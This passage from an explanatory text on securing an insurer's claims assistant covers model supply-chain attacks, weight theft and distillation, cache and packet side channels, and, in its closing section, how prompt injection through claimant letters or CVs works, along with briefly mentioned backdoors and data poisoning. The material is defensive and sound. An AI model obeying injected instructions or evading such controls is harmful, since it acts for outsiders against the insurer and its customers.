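*Differential privacy* limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. The training software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise to every adjustment of the weights. Formally, let M be the training procedure, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible results. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

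Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε (epsilon) measures how much the record may affect the result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the record makes no difference. Ignoring δ, at ε = 2 including the record can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the record was in the training data could become at most 88% sure by studying the model. At ε = 8, the factor is nearly 3,000 and the limit is 99.97%. This is a very weak guarantee, although real attacks usually achieve much less than the worst case.

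Szep and colleagues tested differential privacy with values of ε between 2 and 8. On the hospital records, it reduced how often the model produced any name from the dataset by over 60%, more than any other method they tried. But training was unstable and took longer, results varied a lot between runs, and the models sometimes produced repetitive text. Training the finished model to prefer text with the names masked gave steadier results and took less computing, but it provided no formal privacy guarantee.

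Differential privacy is also a poor match for file permissions. The standard guarantee covers one record, but a fraud case might consist of 20 documents with the same information. For a group of k records, the guarantee weakens to kε, so an ε of 2 becomes 40 for this case, which is practically no protection. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an ε small enough to protect such groups would make the model useless. The noise also degrades the model equally for all users, whether they are fraud investigators who may read the whole case or salespeople who may read none of it.

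### Looking up restricted facts

The insurer can instead leave restricted facts out of the fine-tuning data and keep them in the document store, where software can check the user's permissions at every search. A deletion or a change to an access list can then take effect at the next search, without retraining.

Retrieval gives the model more text to read each time. Five documents of 1,000 tokens each add 5,000 tokens to every question, and the company pays for them again whenever somebody asks. Bhatt and colleagues, citing earlier studies, argue that fine-tuning is better at giving a model knowledge of a field, and that retrieval should supplement it rather than replace it. That is plausible for terminology and house style, but less so for the facts of a particular claim, which may change from week to week and which a handler needs to have exactly right.

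For the claims assistant, this suggests fine-tuning on the general guidance and old claim letters with the names and amounts removed, and restricting the model to the 400 people who could have read the originals. The fraud files stay in the store, where investigators can search them but claims handlers should not be able to.

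## Model files between training and deployment

After fine-tuning, the insurer has to move the file of new weights to the server that will run the assistant. The original model also arrived as a file. At each stop on the way, some person or program has permission to write to the file, and the next program usually loads whatever file is there.

### From the publisher to the inference server

The original model's publisher copies it from a training cluster to a public repository, most likely Hugging Face, the largest one. The insurer downloads it, fine-tunes it and saves the result in a *model registry*, an internal store for every version of a model. A deployment tool then copies one version to the inference server, often through temporary storage.

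| Place | Who can normally write to the file | How an outsider might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Training software, some engineers | Steal an engineer's login |
| Public repository | The publisher's account, the site's operator | Take over the account or its old name |
| Model registry | Fine-tuning software, staff who manage models | Steal a staff login |
| Temporary storage | The upload tool, the storage's owner | Create the storage first |
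| Inference server | The deployment tool, administrators | Break into the deployment tool |

Repository operators are realistic targets. AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself in 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

*Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a flaw in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. The software first copied the model to a temporary online storage area called a bucket. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the software generated a name from the customer's project ID and region, and checked only whether a bucket of that name existed. An attacker who knew the project ID could create the bucket first, in their own account, and let any logged-in Google Cloud user read and write there.

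In Unit 42's test, the attacker's program detected the victim's model 0.8 seconds after it arrived and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement at about 2.5 seconds. When the victim deployed the model, the replacement ran the attacker's code and sent the attacker an access token that also gave read access to other models in the same Google-managed project.

Every login in this attack was genuine, but the upload software never checked who owned the bucket. Google first added a random part to the bucket names and then, in April 2026, added the ownership check. The security flaw and its fix were ordinary, but the file format made the flaw much more serious.

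### Formats that run code when loaded

The replacement model could run code because it was in *pickle*, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and loading the file carries them out. Most do routine work, such as making a list and putting numbers in it, but others can import a Python function and call it with arguments from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a simple attack in which one instruction imports the function that runs operating system commands, and another calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs with the permissions of the program loading the model, before that program can inspect the result.

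Pickle therefore mixes commands with data, but unlike with prompts, developers can separate the two. A *safetensors* file contains only the name, number type and dimensions of each table of weights, followed by the numbers. Loading it doesn't run any code from the file unless the loading software has a bug. Safetensors can't save almost any Python object, as pickle can, but storing weights doesn't require that. GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, also holds only data.

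Pickle is still widely used, in new repositories as well as older ones. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created in the year to June 2026 and had over 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. However, *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle copy in the same repository, so some of those downloads may have been of the safetensors copy.

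Hugging Face scans pickle files for dangerous instructions, but scanners sometimes flag harmless files and miss dangerous ones. Hugging Face had marked 21 files in Qin and colleagues' sample as unsafe, and all 21 were harmless. PickleScan, one of the scanners it uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files. PickleScan and two other scanners also failed to read any of seven test files whose pickle data was packed in a way that only the loading software could read.

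Qin and colleagues' own scanner traces what the instructions would do without running the risky ones, then uses a language model to classify the behaviour as malicious or harmless. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. An attacker might try to influence the language model's classification with text in the file. A restricted loader, which runs only approved functions, is another option, but the one proposed in *PickleBall* failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

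A safe format for the weights doesn't protect the user from the other files in the download. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports a case that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. A fake model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files. If the user had told the loading software to trust code from the repository, those files would run before any weights loaded. The same account later published a model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

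Data-only files can also carry an attack that depends on the user. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for remotely controlling Windows computers after the last table of weights in a GGUF file. Loading the model did not run the program. The attacker later altered the file's *chat template*, which formats a conversation as text for the model, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. A user still had to run the command, so the number of downloads is an upper limit on the number of victims.

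Faisal (2026) adds in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Five malicious models among these is about one in 45,000. The true rate is probably higher, because a scan on a single day misses malicious models that the site has already removed, such as the 13 it disabled two days earlier. Even so, a company that downloads a well-known model is unlikely to get a malicious one by chance. It has more reason to worry about an attacker replacing that model.

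### Old names with new owners

The insurer's download script requests a model by publisher name and model name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model under it. Similarly, when a web domain that hosts images for a dataset lapses, anyone can register the domain and serve different images.

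If the publisher closes its account, the insurer's script stops working and somebody will probably investigate. The closure is harder to notice if another company has taken over the publisher. Suppose the publisher transfers its models to the new owner's account and then deletes its own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so the script keeps working. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model, the redirect stops and the script downloads the attacker's file without ever having failed.

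Saraf and Balassiano tried this on models offered to cloud customers through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. For each platform, they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model with hidden code, and gained control of the environment that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names open to the same attack. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and blocks their deployment.

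The insurer can protect itself by *pinning*, which means requesting one exact version by its identifier as well as by name. An attacker's new repository wouldn't contain that version, so the download would fail. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend keeping a checked copy in the company's own storage. Both measures work only if the insurer started with the right file.

### Signing a model and checking the signature

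A hash on the download page is weak evidence that the file is the right one, since an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. A *digital signature* solves this problem. It is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for applying signatures to models, from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

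1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including configuration files, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with the private key and saves the list and signature in a separate file.
3. The recipient's software computes the hashes again from its own copy and compares them with the list.
4. It checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the key belongs to the expected publisher.
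5. It loads the model only if all these checks succeed.

The recipient has to know whose signature to expect. An attacker who takes over an abandoned name can sign the replacement model, but not as the original publisher. IBM's instructions for its Granite models therefore have users check for a particular IBM email address. With Sigstore, one of the signing services that the standard supports, a publisher can sign by logging in to an account instead of guarding a long-lived key. Anyone who takes over that account could sign as the publisher.

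The inference server has to check the copy of the model file that it is about to load. A check after loading is too late, because a pickle file can do damage while it loads. A check at upload wouldn't have caught the Vertex AI attack, because the attacker replaced the file about a second later. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover the insurer's fine-tuned weights, so the insurer should sign its own model. RAND, an American research institute, lists signing and other integrity checks among the controls for every stage of an AI system's life.

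Adoption has started, but it's unclear what share of published models are signed or how many users check the signatures. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped to develop the standard, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it, and IBM signs its Granite models.

A valid signature proves who released the model and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model behaves well. If a publisher unknowingly trains on 250 poisoned documents and signs the result, the backdoored model will pass every signature check. A signed pickle file can still run code. Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers include details such as training data sources under the signature. That would help the insurer find out which of its models came from a bad dataset, once somebody had discovered the problem.

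### Weight theft and transfer limits

Conventional network controls are much better at stopping theft of the weights. A firewall can't detect a backdoor in a model, but it can measure outgoing traffic, and a large model's weights take up many bytes. A company can put the machines that hold the weights in their own network zone and limit the rate of *egress*, the traffic leaving that zone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they broke in.

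A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. The time needed to copy it out is its size divided by the permitted rate:

- at 10 megabytes a second, 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours
- at 100 kilobytes a second, 10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10 million seconds, or about 116 days

The calculation assumes that the thief gets the whole allowance and sends the file uncompressed. It also assumes that the limit covers all exits combined, including backups, log files and administrators' connections. If the limit of 100 kilobytes a second applied to each connection separately, a thief with 100 connections could again copy the file out in 28 hours. A network limit also doesn't prevent someone from taking the file out on a removable disk.

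Compression can make model weights much easier to steal. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that a thief can compress weights far more than someone who needs to run the model in compressed form, because the thief can repair the damage later with some extra training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 16 with little loss of accuracy after retraining, and they estimate that a factor of up to 100 may be possible. The evidence for the higher figure is weaker because it comes largely from measuring how closely compressed weights matched the originals, rather than from testing repaired models.

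| Compression | Data to send | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | 1.7 hours | 7.2 days |
| 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

The extra time helps only if defenders might detect the theft before it finishes. In Brown and colleagues' model, defenders have a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 5%, a thief who needs 116 days has a 0.3% chance of success, while one who needs 7.2 days has a 69% chance. A company should therefore set its limit based on the AI model's compressed size.

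The limit also has to leave room for the model's replies. A reply generated at 50 tokens a second uses roughly 200 bytes a second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows about 500 replies at once, enough for the insurer's 400 claims staff. A public service producing a million replies at once would need 200 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that could copy an uncompressed terabyte in 83 minutes. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the replies, which would allow a lower limit because text compresses better than weights do.

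Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary egress limits and expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected became very difficult. It also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft meant to protect against the most capable governments, goes further by having hardware enforce the limit and moving larger transfers on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

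That condition can fail for the insurer. Its original model is public, so a thief needs only what fine-tuning added. If the model has 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, the full file is 14 gigabytes and would take 39 hours to copy at 100 kilobytes a second. An adapter with 0.8% as many parameters would take about 19 minutes, and it might contain memorised details from claim letters. The insurer has to protect an adapter with access checks and encryption, as it would any other small confidential file.

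A transfer limit also does not prevent *distillation*, training another model on the answers of the one being copied. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six AI companies based in China of doing this on a large scale to American models. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform considerably worse than the originals. But the copier does not need the weights file, only answers from the service that the company provides to its customers.

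## Inference servers shared by many users

The insurer's assistant runs on rented hardware that also handles other companies' requests. Each user logs in separately, but their text then goes through the same processors and memory. Software on the server has to keep one customer's text away from another's.

### Batches and key-value caches

To produce one token, a server has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory, which is about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. If it served one user at a time, its processors would spend most of their time waiting. It therefore groups requests into a *batch* and produces the next token for all of them each time it reads the weights. If the insurer and a hospital rent the same underlying model, a question about a windscreen may share a batch with a patient's discharge letter. The server calculates the replies separately, but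 it holds both texts in memory at once.

For every token it reads, the model also computes two lists of numbers in each of its layers, a key and a value. When it produces later tokens, it uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter and takes information from their values. The server stores these intermediate results in a *key-value cache*, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. In a model with 32 layers, where each key and each value is 4,096 numbers of two bytes, one token takes up

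2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

or about half a megabyte. A 5,000-token prompt takes up 2.6 gigabytes, though many newer models need less.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts open with the same text, the server can reuse the keys and values for the shared opening without changing the model's behaviour. This is called prompt caching. It suits the insurer, whose instructions to the assistant come first in every request. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, cites early tests in which caching made graphics processors 1.5 to 10 times as fast, and notes that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached tokens on its GPT-5 models. If 4,000 tokens of a 5,000-token prompt are in the cache, the price of the prompt falls by 72%.

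A cache saves the most work when all customers can reuse one another's results, but this sharing also creates a connection between customers whom the login was supposed to keep separate.

### Detecting other customers' prompts

The first token of a reply usually arrives sooner when the start of the prompt is cached, and anyone with an account can measure the delay. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this to find out which providers shared caches between users. From a "victim" account, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. From an "attacker" account, they then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and measured the time to the first token. For comparison, they timed prompts of fresh random letters, which no cache could contain. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported a shared cache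 only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into lists of numbers for searching. Its chat model and Anthropic's shared cached text only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said. Gu and colleagues reported the results to the providers, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed its leak before the paper came out.

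The attack reveals whether somebody has recently sent a text with a particular opening. In a takeover, for example, one side could send the first pages of a draft contract to learn whether the other side had just given the same pages to a model. Gu and colleagues couldn't recover an unknown prompt word by word, because they couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token. Repeating a guess doesn't help, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache. The signal also faded with prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens. They thought a form with known wording and a few blanks for personal details might be an easier target.

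Giving each customer a separate cache closes the leak, because an attacker's prompt can then match only text from the attacker's own account. However, the server has to repeat work. Suppose 100 customers use a coding tool that puts the same 3,000 tokens of instructions at the start of every prompt. With the model above, a shared cache processes those instructions once and stores them in 1.6 gigabytes, while separate caches process them 100 times and need 157 gigabytes. Gu and colleagues expect the overall loss to be modest, since unrelated users seldom send prompts that begin with the same long text. A provider could also keep a shared cache and delay cached replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. This would still save processing time, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

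If the insurer counts as one customer, its departments still share a cache, and a claims handler could in principle check whether the fraud team had asked about a certain letter. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies register such departments as separate organisations.

Separate caches also require the provider to know who its customers are. OpenRouter is a gateway that lets people use many providers' models through one account, and it normally logs in to each provider with its own credentials. In late 2025, Fahey repeated the timing test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. None of them shared cached text between accounts that connected directly, but all three shared it between users who connected through OpenRouter. Groq's replies, which include the number of tokens that came from the cache, showed a match in 100% of the tests between different users. OpenAI's replies showed a match in 4.8%,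 and response times revealed the sharing at Fireworks. The sharing stopped when users had OpenRouter log in with their own provider credentials.

Each provider had correctly authenticated OpenRouter and treated it as one principal, although thousands of strangers may have been sharing its account. Fahey suggests that gateways pass on an identifier for each user and that providers use it to keep each user's cache separate. Fahey also warns that attackers could reconstruct whole prompts through shared caches, but didn't attempt it. Gu and colleagues had tried without success.

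### Packet sizes and timing

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a conversation without an account. Chat services usually send each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the token but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so a longer token produces a larger packet. The owner of a café's wi-fi, an internet provider or a government can record the size and timing of the packets.

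In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this record reveals the topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, holding out 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

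The score combines the share of flagged conversations that were on the topic with the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flagged. A perfect classifier gets 100%. The best classifier scored 98% or more on 13 of the models, including some from OpenAI, Mistral and xAI. It scored between 82% and 84% on Google's models, which send many tokens at a time.

Nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering, far more than is realistic, so McDonald and Bar Or projected the results to one such conversation among 10,000 others. For 17 models, they calculated that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. The evidence for this is limited, because they had only 11,716 unrelated questions to test for false alarms. One false alarm among those questions would mean 0.85 per 10,000 conversations, compared with 0.2 correct detections,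 so only 19% of the flagged conversations would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or ask readers to interpret the projection conservatively.

They also tried three protections on GPT-4o mini, which was harder to protect than most of the models.

| Protection | Score without it | Score with it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Somewhat more data |
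| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth replies |
| Inserting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

A score of 93% still looks high, but it can be nearly useless for finding rare conversations. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% in the main experiment. An eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the target conversations on it would get about 42 false alarms for every correct detection. (Catching only a twentieth of them produced no false alarms in the test.)

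By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed protections, while several other providers had declined or not replied. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, Microsoft judges that adding random text has made the attack no longer a practical risk on its own service. It advises worried users to connect through a VPN or choose a service that sends the whole reply at once.

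### Containers and servers open to the internet

Caches and packet sizes leak small amounts of information, but a flaw in the software beneath the model can expose everything on the machine. Cloud companies often separate customers with *containers*. A container gives a program its own files and view of the machine, but shares an operating system with the other containers there. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. The flaw allowed a malicious container to take full control of the host machine.

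The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. An attacker could have read or altered the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. Some services let any paying customer run a container, so the attacker might have had a valid login. The boundary that failed was between the container and its host. NVIDIA fixed the toolkit in version 1.17.8, and cloud companies had to install the update. For very sensitive work, a company can pay for a *virtual machine*, which has its own operating system and is generally harder to escape from, or for a whole physical machine.

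Other servers are exposed because nobody restricted access to them. Some inference software, such as Ollama, doesn't require a login by default, because its developers expect it to accept requests only from the computer it runs on. An administrator may open it to the network so that colleagues can use it. If no firewall protects it, anyone who finds the address can run up the owner's computing bill. At the insurer, they could also ask the fine-tuned model about claim files it has memorised.

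Attackers look for such machines. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used AI to speed up mass scanning of the internet for vulnerable systems. But conventional security solves this problem, because a firewall rule and a login would stop strangers from using the server.

### Copying a model through valid accounts

A login is much less effective against distillation, because someone copying a model can log in as an ordinary customer. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. The people who opened the accounts had lied about who they were, but the logins worked as intended, and Claude would have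 answered the same questions for any customer.

In Anthropic's example of a typical prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. A real analyst might well send this prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. An access check evaluates one request at a time, and it allowed each of these. Anthropic objects to how the companies used the combined answers.

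In September 2026, Anthropic published larger figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic made these counts itself, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors. In a joint advisory that month, NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused most of the same companies. The counts don't measure how much the copied models improved.

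A *rate limit*, which caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time, does little against so many accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier count by Anthropic, of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. At its later peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 each. A limit of 500 a day would have reduced that volume, but 6,000 accounts could have restored it. Rate limits make the copier open more accounts, and a low enough limit would also hinder honest customers.

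Linking accounts to each other is more promising. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. With enough of these signs, Anthropic can ban a whole network at once. It also asks users it suspects to verify their identity. But after Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Services that resell access also mix the copier's requests with those of unrelated customers, and some use keys stolen from legitimate companies.

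The requests may even come from real people with ordinary questions. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Anthropic in ten days, mostly to Claude's Opus models. It showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One engineer's requests contained working credentials for several large Chinese companies. He had logged in to Moonshot and could not have known that it was sending his text to Anthropic.

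A provider can see only its own traffic, and NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and resellers. The agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and gateways compare what they observe, and watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. Neither measure would detect a purchase like that of SenseTime, another Chinese company, which bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from vendors who had collected them. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but a wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it.

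### Confidential computing

Whoever controls the host machine can normally read the prompts in its memory, because the server has to decrypt them before the model can use them. *Confidential computing* is a way of running software on a machine without trusting the people who operate it. It combines encrypted memory with proof of which software is running:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that stays inside the chip.
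2. It computes a hash of the software loaded there and signs the hash with another key, which the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it expects.
4. If they match, it sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected software can read it.

The proof in the middle two steps is called *remote attestation*. It resembles checking the signature on a model file, but it also covers the running program. For a language model, the protection has to extend to the graphics processor, because it holds most of the prompt's key-value cache.

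If the insurer uses confidential computing, it no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators or the host's operating system to keep its prompts secret. An attacker who escaped from a neighbouring container would find the insurer's memory encrypted. Confidential computing can also stop the cloud company from copying the weights. The insurer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever wrote the protected software. A matching hash shows which version the server is running, but somebody competent has to have inspected that version for problems such as a hidden log of prompts. Manufacturers also tend to exclude some physical attacks on the hardware from the protection they promise.

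Confidential computing does not prevent leaks that come from the protected software working normally. If that software shares one cache among all its customers, they can still learn about each other's prompts from response times. Packets leaving the server still have the same sizes, and a distiller with a valid account receives the same answers. A backdoored model keeps its backdoor, and attestation may confirm that it is the model the insurer meant to load. Whatever the claimant wrote in the letter would also still reach the model.

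## Prompts that mix instructions with outside text

When a handler asks the assistant to deal with a claim for a cracked windscreen, ordinary software first joins everything for the context window into one text, starting with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions written by the insurer's developers. For this claim, the text might consist of the following:

| Part of the context window | Who wrote it | Tokens |
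|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The insurer's developers | 1,500 |
| Request | The claims handler | 20 |
| Claim form and letter | The claimant | 900 |
| Repair invoice | A garage | 400 |
| Payment limit, from a tool | The insurer's own software | 30 |

The model receives these as a single sequence of 2,850 tokens, of which the handler wrote 20 and people outside the company wrote 1,300. The handler's login identifies who opened the session, and the access check confirms that she may read the claim file, but neither identifies who wrote each sentence in the context window.

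Any of those outsiders can attempt a prompt injection. David C, who dates the term to 2022, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV. The recruiter's software puts the CV into a prompt with instructions to score it, and the model may follow the applicant's hidden request. Security researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the applicant never uses the recruiter's system. In a *direct* injection, the attacker types the text into the system.

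### Role markers

Developers use software that inserts special tokens to mark where the system prompt, the user's request and each tool result begin. Carefully written software also prevents outside text from producing these tokens, so whoever wrote that text can't forge a marker by typing one.

The markers influence the model because developers train it on many examples in which the right reply follows the instructions after one kind of marker and treats the text after another kind as material to work on. This makes the model more likely to do the same in use. But a marker is only another token in the sequence, and it doesn't block anything. When the model chooses its next token, it draws on the keys and values of the letter as well as those of the system prompt, because the handler needs the date and the amount from the letter. In an access check, by contrast, separate software refuses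 a forbidden request whatever its wording.

Developers can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore every request in a document. The claimant may ask the insurer to pay the garage directly, and the handler needs to know that. Whether a sentence is information for the handler or an attempt to direct the model depends on its meaning. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the point where outside content enters the context window as a trust boundary. It describes role separation and similar markings as helpful but not yet reliable.

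### The comparison with SQL injection

When the insurer's website looks up a customer with a parameterised query, it sends the database two separate things:

- Command: `SELECT * FROM claims WHERE surname = ?`
- Value: `O'Brien`

The database works out what the command means before it uses the value, so the apostrophe in the name is just a character.

A developer can write a prompt that looks similar, with an instruction to summarise a letter and a slot for the letter. But filling the slot only makes a longer text for the model to continue, so David C sees no equivalent of the parameterised query. He sees marking the data, training the model to prioritise instructions, and scanning for attacks as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as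 parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit the damage it can do.

This argument shows that there is no guarantee, but it doesn't show how often models fail. A human clerk also reads both instructions and letters, and seldom obeys an order in a stranger's letter. A well-trained model might become as reliable. However, an attacker can often rent the model that the insurer uses and try thousands of letters on it before sending one, which isn't possible with the insurer's clerk.

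### The least trusted input

Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, gave a simple rule for systems without such a guarantee. A model deserves exactly as much trust as the least trusted input it receives:

trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), trust(input₂), …, trust(inputₙ))

Suppose a claimant emails the insurer to say that a garage has replaced her windscreen for $340. The insurer gives its developers' instructions a trust level of 3, the handler's request 2 and the claimant's email 1. The assistant reads all three, so

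trust(output) = min(3, 2, 1) = 1

The assistant should then be able to do only what the claimant could do herself, such as checking the status of her claim or adding a document to it. It should not be able to approve the $340, even though the handler is allowed to. David C also recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of a party while it processes that party's text, an approach he takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

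The rule uses a minimum because adding trusted text doesn't make untrusted text safer. Another 10,000 tokens of company policy would leave the result at 1. Anything the model writes also gets the low level. If the assistant summarises the email and a second model reads only the summary, the second model's output has level 1 too. Brauchler applies this even to "watchdog" models that check other models' work.

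The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, when Kenneth Biba proposed a model of *integrity* (protection against improper changes) in which every program and file has a level. In one version, a program that reads a less trusted file drops to that file's level and can no longer change more trusted files. A stricter version doesn't let the program read the file at all. Biba's model uses levels to protect integrity, as ADEPT used them to protect secrecy. Brauchler's rule amounts to applying the first version of Biba's model to a context window.

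A well-known drawback of the first version is that programs tend to sink to the lowest level as they read more files, until they can't do their jobs. An assistant can recover more easily, because a new conversation starts with an empty context window. This works only if the software doesn't copy anything from the old conversation into the new one.

The formula also leaves out the weights, which affect every output. If the insurer downloaded a model with a backdoor, the model's output might be untrustworthy even when the insurer's own staff wrote every text in the context window. The formula should therefore include the trust level of the weights.

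### When the outside text is only quoted

Under this rule, an assistant can still quote an email without lowering the level of its own reply, because the model doesn't need to read the email. Suppose the handler wants to send a short reply with the claimant's message copied below it. Brauchler recommends having the model write the reply with a placeholder at the bottom, which ordinary software then replaces with the message. The model has read only text of level 2 or above, so its reply keeps level 2. The copied message still has level 1, which matters if another model later reads the whole email.

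If the handler asks the assistant to pick out and quote the most important sentence, the model has to read the entire message. Even with quotation marks around the result, the message could have influenced everything else the model wrote, so the rule isn't too strict here.

Many tasks fall somewhere between these two. One model can read the email and pass on only a number, or a choice from a fixed list, to a second model with more permissions. In Brauchler's example, a model without purchasing rights reads product reviews and passes on only the ID number of a raincoat. A fake review can still affect which raincoat the first model picks, but an ID number can't contain an instruction to buy a hundred of them. A claimant can also put a false price in her email, and 900 will reach the second model just as 340 would. A developer may therefore want to ask separately whether a value is true and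 whether it can make the model do something else, although the formula combines these questions.

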